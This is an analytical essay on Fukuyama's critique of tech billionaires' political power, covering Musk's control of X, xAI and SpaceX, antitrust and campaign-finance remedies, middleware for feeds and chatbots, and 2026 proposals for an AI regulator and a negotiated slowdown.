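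He made the charge in conversation and quoted none of the three. Thiel would reject it. According to the economist Benn Steil's *Fukuyama, Thiel, and the Revenge of the Last Man*, a Project Syndicate essay republished by the Council on Foreign Relations, Thiel holds that the growing political influence of technology companies promotes liberty because it breaks up entrenched centers of power. But the companies are becoming such centers themselves, which weakens Thiel's argument.

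Fukuyama opposes rule by the clever because being good at mathematics or engineering does not make someone good at politics. Political judgment depends on context. A policy that works in China may fail in India, or succeed in one Indian state and fail in the next, and a leader has to know how it will affect different classes of people and what their traditions are. In the same conversation, he criticized DOGE for a different reason. Musk repeated a conservative belief that federal officials have too much freedom, while Fukuyama thinks they have too little, because they must follow thousands of pages of rules even to buy a desk. He thinks anyone who wanted a more efficient government would let them use their own judgment.

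Fukuyama explains why such men enter politics by "megalothymia", his term for the desire to be recognized as superior to others. In *The End of History and the Last Man*, he argued that capitalism gives ambitious people a safe outlet, since someone busy making a fortune stays out of politics and the army. Steil thinks Thiel's career discredits this idea, because Thiel made his money and then financed the campaigns of Trump, JD Vance and other Republicans. Fukuyama now seems to accept much of the criticism, at least about Musk. When Walker asked where such people would turn if machines did all the work, he replied that Trump and Musk were already intervening in politics "because of their megalothymia", with terrible consequences.

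This explanation fits uneasily with the Berlusconi pattern, in which an oligarch enters politics to protect his companies. Fukuyama says that Musk alienated Tesla's most important customers, which a desire for recognition explains better than self-interest does. A desire for recognition would also make Musk's behavior harder to predict than if he only wanted contracts. The two motives can coexist, however, and SpaceX, which depends much more on the government than on liberal car buyers, had a lot to gain.

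### What Musk controls in AI

Musk's AI company, xAI, makes the chatbot Grok, which competes with the models of OpenAI and Anthropic. xAI bought X in 2025, and SpaceX then absorbed xAI. SpaceX therefore owns a major social media platform, an AI developer, the Starlink satellite network and the rockets that launch its satellites. Before SpaceX's stock-market listing, AFP's *All in on Musk, SpaceX's self-declared 'dream weaver'* (2026) reported that Musk would be the company's chief executive, chief technology officer and chairman, with more than 82 percent of the votes.

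Those votes weaken another of Splice Today's objections, that the market disciplines Musk every day. A clumsy post can wipe billions off his fortune, and Rockefeller never had to answer to millions of small investors. But investors who dislike how Musk runs SpaceX cannot outvote him, so they can only sell their shares. They also have no reason to punish a political slant on X or in Grok unless it costs the company money.

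Fukuyama's two columns on Musk do not mention xAI, but his argument extends naturally to it. An owner who controls both a feed and a chatbot can influence which stories people see and what answer they get when they ask whether a story is true. Grok would be more worrying if it were the only chatbot people used, but it has larger competitors, and users can easily check its answers against theirs.

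Quinn Slobodian and Ben Tarnoff, who wrote the book *Muskism*, see a source of power that does not depend on persuading voters. In the podcast conversation *Elon Musk Is Reinventing Capitalism* (Bateman, Tarnoff and Slobodian, 2026), they discuss how governments come to depend on Musk's companies. SpaceX launches almost everything the US government sends into orbit, armies use Starlink, and parts of the federal government have begun to build xAI's products into their systems. A government that cannot easily replace a supplier has to be careful about offending its owner, which gives Musk a kind of leverage that Berlusconi never got from his television channels.

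### Whether the billionaires or the president hold the power

The real power may still lie in the White House, even if all this is alarming. Unlike Berlusconi, who held office himself, Musk can never be president because he was born in South Africa, so he needs the favor of someone who can. Fukuyama told Walker that Trump would drop Musk "the moment that he becomes a political liability", and that this would probably happen soon.

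Musk left the government in May 2025, and the two men quarreled publicly within days. Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies. Musk threatened to retire the SpaceX capsule that carries American astronauts, but withdrew the threat within hours. Fukuyama had predicted the break but not the reconciliation that followed. After they reconciled, Musk spent more on Republicans than he had in 2024. The quarrel suggests that each man could hurt the other, but Trump could have harmed Musk's companies with a few decisions, while Musk would have had to give up his largest customer to carry out his threat.

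Fukuyama's recent work gives the president a larger role than his columns about oligarchs do. He calls the change under Trump "repatrimonialization", a return to patrimonial government, in which the ruler treats the state as his own property and rewards family and friends. In the second part of his UnPopulist interview, *Liberal Democracy Will Revive Because There Is No Better Alternative* (2026), Dalmia described his view as being that people are always tempted to slide back into this kind of rule and that the tendency has reasserted itself under Trump, and Fukuyama replied that she had summarized it very well. The political scientists Stephen Hanson and Jeffrey Kopstein also see Trump as a patrimonial leader. In their account, as UC Irvine's *Defining Donald Trump* (2026) relays it, Trump "tasked" Musk with cutting the state, which makes Musk sound more like a subordinate than a partner.

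The two accounts are compatible. If a president awards contracts and approves mergers according to personal loyalty, rich people have more reason to buy his favor, but that favor is less secure because he can withdraw it. Under a neutral state, a billionaire gains less from political friends and needs them less. Fukuyama fears both oligarchs and this kind of president, and the oligarchs would be most active, and most dependent, under such a president.

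A government can also restrain an owner without its rulers treating the state as their personal property. When Musk defied Brazilian court orders in 2024, the country's Supreme Court blocked X for about forty days, until he paid the fines and complied. In the United States, Musk now wants to merge SpaceX and Tesla. Democrats, who take control of Congress in January 2027, have signaled that they will examine the deal closely and have promised to investigate his businesses and his ties to Trump. Musk's donations may have earned him Trump's help with the merger, but they have also given Trump's opponents a reason to look into his companies.

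## The remedies he proposes and the objections to them

Fukuyama thinks American courts now apply antitrust law too narrowly. Under the consumer welfare standard, which Robert Bork, George Stigler and other Chicago School academics promoted, judges look only at how a merger or business practice affects consumers, chiefly through price and efficiency. Suppose the owner of a social network buys a chain of newspapers, cuts their costs and lowers the subscription price. A court applying this standard would have little reason to object, even if the owner now controlled most of the news that people in a swing state read. In *Our Coming Plutocracy*, Fukuyama complains that American antitrust law takes no account of such political harm.

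Fukuyama also doubts that the standard has served consumers well. In the last part of *Economies of Scale*, he argues that large firms eventually "spend more time suppressing competition than innovating". He cites the economist Thomas Philippon, who found that American prices had risen above European ones in recent decades and attributed this to the European Union's stricter enforcement of competition law. This finding supports stricter enforcement rather than a new standard, because high prices already count as a harm under the existing one. Philippon's best-known examples, such as mobile phone plans and air fares, are also things people pay for, so they are weak evidence about free search engines or social networks.

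Judges would find it hard to add political harm to the test. Economists can estimate a price increase, but there is no agreed measure of an owner's influence over voters. Officials would need a lot of discretion to decide which firms were politically dangerous, and a president could use that discretion to block a critic's merger and approve a supporter's.

### Why he doubts break-ups

Fukuyama, Richman and Goel argued in *Foreign Affairs* that antitrust action was not necessarily the best answer to the platforms' political power. A case can take many years, and network effects could let one piece of a divided Facebook grow until it replaced the original. If a court split a network of 200 million people into one of 110 million and one of 90 million, a newcomer would probably find more friends on the larger one, and each person who joined it would make it more attractive to the next.

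The Facebook case supports their doubts about speed. The Federal Trade Commission sued the company in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, and lost in November 2025, when a judge found that the company, by then called Meta, faced real competition from TikTok and YouTube. The legal question is far from Fukuyama's, because competition from TikTok mattered to the judge but doesn't stop TikTok's owners from slanting what their own users see.

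Network effects are much weaker for AI than for social networks, so a court could split a lab in two, give both companies copies of the same model, and expect both to keep customers. But each would have to pay for its own next model, so economies of scale might still push them to merge or drive one out of the market. Break-ups therefore look more feasible for AI labs, though not obviously more lasting.

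In his 2021 essay in the Journal of Democracy, Fukuyama also found three other approaches inadequate: government regulation of content, privacy law, and data portability, which would let users take their data to a competitor. Portability is limited because users who move their photographs and contacts to a new network can't make their friends follow.

### Campaign spending

Owners also gain influence through campaign spending, and Fukuyama objects to *Citizens United*, the Supreme Court's 2010 ruling on it. In *Our Coming Plutocracy*, he accepts that corporations and rich people may have speech rights, but writes that wealth has become so concentrated that the speech of a few people is "vastly more impactful than that of the rest of us".

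Reversing *Citizens United* would accomplish less than this suggests. The 2010 ruling allowed corporations and unions to spend on elections independently of candidates, and a lower court soon relied on it to allow unlimited donations to super PACs, through which Elon Musk has spent most of his political money. But the Supreme Court had already protected independent spending by individuals in *Buckley v. Valeo* in 1976. If the Court reversed only *Citizens United*, Musk might have to stop making huge donations to super PACs, but he could still buy advertisements himself. He could also keep promoting candidates on X, which no limit on donations would affect.

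### How middleware would work

Fukuyama's main remedy for platform power is middleware, the independent ranking and filtering software that his Stanford group proposed. In his 2021 essay, he called it "more promising" than the alternatives. The title of his 2023 article, *Why Middleware Is the Only Solution to Platform Power*, suggests that he had become more confident.

Suppose a Facebook user wants less outrage and more local news. She picks a middleware provider, which could be a company, a university or a newspaper. Facebook still stores the posts and runs the network, but it gives the provider access to the posts she could see. The provider scores or labels them by its own published criteria, and Facebook shows them to her in the resulting order. Her neighbor can choose a different provider and still keep in touch with the same friends. The main advantage over breaking up the company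 is that users can avoid the owner's ranking without leaving the network.

According to Tech Policy Press' *Scholars Reckon with Democracy and Social Media*, Fukuyama accepts that government would need to set rules for the interfaces between platforms and providers, and to require platforms to share revenue with the providers. Providers would then earn part of their income from the advertising shown beside the posts they rank, but this would also give them a reason to keep people scrolling, the incentive Fukuyama blames for much of what the platforms do now.

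### Objections to middleware

Daphne Keller, a Stanford specialist in internet law, supported the idea in her 2021 reply in the Journal of Democracy but identified several practical problems, including cost. A platform can review a post once for all its users, but ten providers might each have to review it, with their own staff who understand many languages and local disputes. Small providers could share the work or buy it from a common supplier, but then a few suppliers might make most of the decisions.

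Privacy is a harder problem because a user's feed includes posts her friends shared only with people they know. She can agree to let a provider read her own posts, but her friends haven't agreed to let it read theirs. The provider could misuse those posts if it sees them, but if it doesn't, the platform has to keep ranking a large part of the feed. Limiting middleware to public posts would be a sensible compromise, since most large-scale political influence happens through public material.

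Critics also worry about echo chambers, because people could choose providers that showed them only what they already believed. According to Tech Policy Press, Fukuyama replies that suppressing harmful but lawful content is not a proper aim of policy in a society that values free speech, and would be technically very difficult. This is a good answer to anyone who wants the government to prevent echo chambers, but it leaves open whether middleware would make them worse. Fukuyama's later view that social media drives polarization makes that question more pressing. Faris and Donovan, who welcomed more user control in *The Future of Platform Power*, doubted that better technology could resolve problems of power in a democracy.

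Users might also ignore the choice. If 90 percent of them kept the platform's own ranking, the platform's owner would still control what they saw. A law could require everyone to pick a provider when they sign in, though many would probably pick the most familiar one.

### The courts and Bluesky

Fukuyama presented the idea of middleware to the Supreme Court in an amicus brief, a submission from someone who is not a party to the case. His Stanford profile dates the brief to December 2023. The trade group NetChoice was challenging Texas and Florida laws that limited how platforms could moderate content. Fukuyama writes that the laws were meant to force platforms to carry conservative views, and that the brief against them centered on middleware.

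In July 2024 the Court set aside both lower-court rulings and sent the cases back for fuller analysis. The majority also wrote that the First Amendment protects a platform's selection and ranking of posts in its main feed as expression, and that a state may not interfere just to get the balance of views it prefers. This helped the side Fukuyama supported, but it creates a difficulty for him because Meta could argue that a law forcing it to display someone else's ranking violates its speech rights. Supporters of middleware could answer that the user, not the state, would choose the ranking, and that Meta could still offer its own. It is unclear which argument would win.

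Bluesky, a social network that began as a project at Twitter under Jack Dorsey, avoids the legal problem because it offers the choice voluntarily. Fukuyama cited the project as a precedent in 2021. Bluesky's users can now select feeds built by outsiders and subscribe to independent services that label or hide posts, which shows that the basic design works. Bluesky is a weaker test of the objections because its posts are public and it is far smaller than Facebook.

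In 2024 the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, published *Shaping the Future of Social Media with Middleware*, whose co-authors included Fukuyama and Keller. They noted that middleware had long depended on the major platforms' cooperation, but that the growth of Bluesky and Mastodon, a similar network, had led to more middleware services and made more people aware of them. But the largest platforms have the most of the power that worries Fukuyama, and they still have the least reason to cooperate.

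### Could middleware work for chatbots?

Fukuyama designed middleware for feeds, and extending it to chatbots goes beyond his 2021 proposal. A feed consists of posts that other people wrote, so an outside provider can reorder them. A chatbot writes one answer, and the company that generates it also decides what to leave out.

An independent program could check an AI model's answer and add a warning or a missing fact. It would catch a false date more easily than a slanted selection of facts, because it would have to research the question itself to notice an omission. Another program could send the same question to several companies' models and show where their answers differ. That would expose one owner's bias, but not a bias that all the models share.

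Open-weight models would leave developers with even less control over how information is filtered, and therefore over opinion. A university could download a model, retrain it and publish the instructions it runs on, and users could choose that version over the original. But open weights can also make misuse harder to prevent, because someone else could download the same model and remove its safeguards against helping with cyberattacks.

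### The AI regulator and a negotiated slowdown

Fukuyama now favors government regulation of AI. In 2026 he published a column in Persuasion titled *We Need an AI Regulator*, and in September of that year he supported regulation together with a negotiated slowdown. He did not trust the government to rank political posts, but the risks of AI are different. A bad news filter mostly affects the person who picks it, while a lab that releases a model capable of attacking a power grid endangers people who never chose to use it.

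A slowdown has to be negotiated because a lab that slows down alone falls behind its competitors. The idea was already central to public debate that month. Goertzel (2026) recounts in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading labs to improve their models more slowly. Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed him, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, and the White House pushed back.

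An agreement among the labs alone would raise an antitrust problem, since competitors who agree to hold back their products can look like a cartel. It would also need enforcement. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the industry cannot be relied on to restrain itself, and that Amodei's comparison of outside monitors with bank regulators fails because bank regulators can rely on serious government penalties. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, would instead give the decision to a citizens' assembly independent of both labs and governments. That would address the worry about who decides, but some government would still have to enforce the decision.

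Congress had three major AI proposals before it in early December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, while Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, comes closest to a slowdown because it would let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. But those limits would bind companies under American law, so including Chinese labs in a slowdown would require an agreement with China.

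### Who would control the regulator?

Fukuyama's principle that no democracy can rely on the good intentions of power holders also applies to regulators. The companies know more about their models than any agency does, and they can hire its staff. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thinks Trump is foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but warns against leaving the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In July, the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported that the industry and the administration might soon agree on a body modeled on FINRA, the private organization through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under government supervision. Such a body could attract experts whom the civil service can't afford, but it would depend on the firms it oversees.

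A president could also misuse the regulator, as an episode in June 2026 showed. On June 2 Trump signed an executive order that disclaimed any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" of AI models, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) points out. Ten days later the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to provide its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to any foreign person. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by shutting them down for everyone. Public access to Fable 5 returned on June 30, according to War on the Rocks. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that officials acted in private, on criteria the public had never seen.

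The Cato Institute (2026) concludes that an AI agency modeled on the Food and Drug Administration would probably punish companies the government disliked, a particular danger for a product that can create expressive content. But the government shut down Fable 5 without such an agency. A law with published tests, deadlines and a right of appeal could leave a president less discretion than he has now. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to pass one that also binds future administrations, and War on the Rocks proposes a statutory agency for security reviews.

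Fukuyama objects to the state deciding which political speech people see, which is a reason to limit the agency to judging dangers such as hacking and weapons, and not whether a chatbot is too liberal or too conservative. The agency's location also matters. All three proposals in Congress would put it in the Commerce Department, which issued the Fable 5 order and whose head the president can fire at will.

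The agency would also need capable staff. The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI, partly by gutting agencies. Under Fukuyama's own theory of delegation, such an agency should not have wide discretion until it rebuilds its expertise. Simple rules would be safer in the meantime, but the technology may change too fast for them to work.

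### Would licensing protect the largest labs?

The cost of a license barely depends on a company's size. If testing and paperwork cost $50 million per model, a lab with $100 billion in revenue would spend 0.05 percent of its revenue on each one, while a start-up with $100 million would spend half. Licensing would then add another economy of scale to those that already worry Fukuyama.

Congress could reduce the problem by regulating only the most capable models, which few small companies can afford to train. But a start-up that wanted to challenge the leaders would eventually train a model covered by the rules. Open-weight developers would face a special difficulty because they cannot recall a model after people have downloaded it.

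David Sacks, an investor who has advised Trump on AI, opposes any such agency. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he called it "a DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans wait for driver's licenses, and said it would create long queues and handicap the United States against China. The article replies that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation. That is true, but some of them, such as aircraft manufacturing, also have very few large producers.

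How a slowdown affected the concentration of power would depend on which models it covered. If every lab had to slow down equally, the leaders would keep their lead. If only the most advanced models had to wait, other labs could catch up, which would spread power more widely but also spread dangerous capabilities.

### Passing reforms that powerful firms oppose

All these remedies except voluntary ones like Bluesky's require political action, and Fukuyama's account of oligarchy explains why that is difficult. He concedes that middleware needs regulation and that getting it would be a problem. Only the Supreme Court or a constitutional amendment could undo *Citizens United*, and an amendment needs the approval of 38 states. AI companies and investors finance both sides of the debate about regulation. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict state AI laws, started in 2025 with more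 than $100 million in commitments, and Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that favors regulation.

The objection is serious but not decisive, because Musk's losses in the 2026 midterms showed that money does not always win. Popular anger can also overcome money, as it did in the Progressive Era.

In *Francis Fukuyama's Failures of Imagination*, published in The New Republic, Byrnes (2026) criticizes Fukuyama from the left, arguing that he can see the flaws in his liberal system but "cannot take seriously the type of politics that might address them". The criticism fits Fukuyama's remedies for technology fairly well. Middleware and a regulator would restrict what owners can do with their companies, but would leave them fortunes they could spend fighting the restrictions. Someone further left might add heavy wealth taxes or public ownership of computing power.

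Jacobin, a socialist magazine that interviewed Fukuyama in September 2026, reports that he now describes himself, with some qualifications, as a social democrat, and that he thinks suspicion of the state, on both the left and the right, helped produce America's crisis. In Bauer (2026), *Francis Fukuyama Reflects on His Career and the Challenges Facing Liberal Democracy*, he suggests that the years after Trump may allow civil service reforms that were not possible before. Those reforms could give a regulator the staff it needs. But Trump's term runs until January 2029, and until then Congress would need two-thirds of both houses to override his veto.
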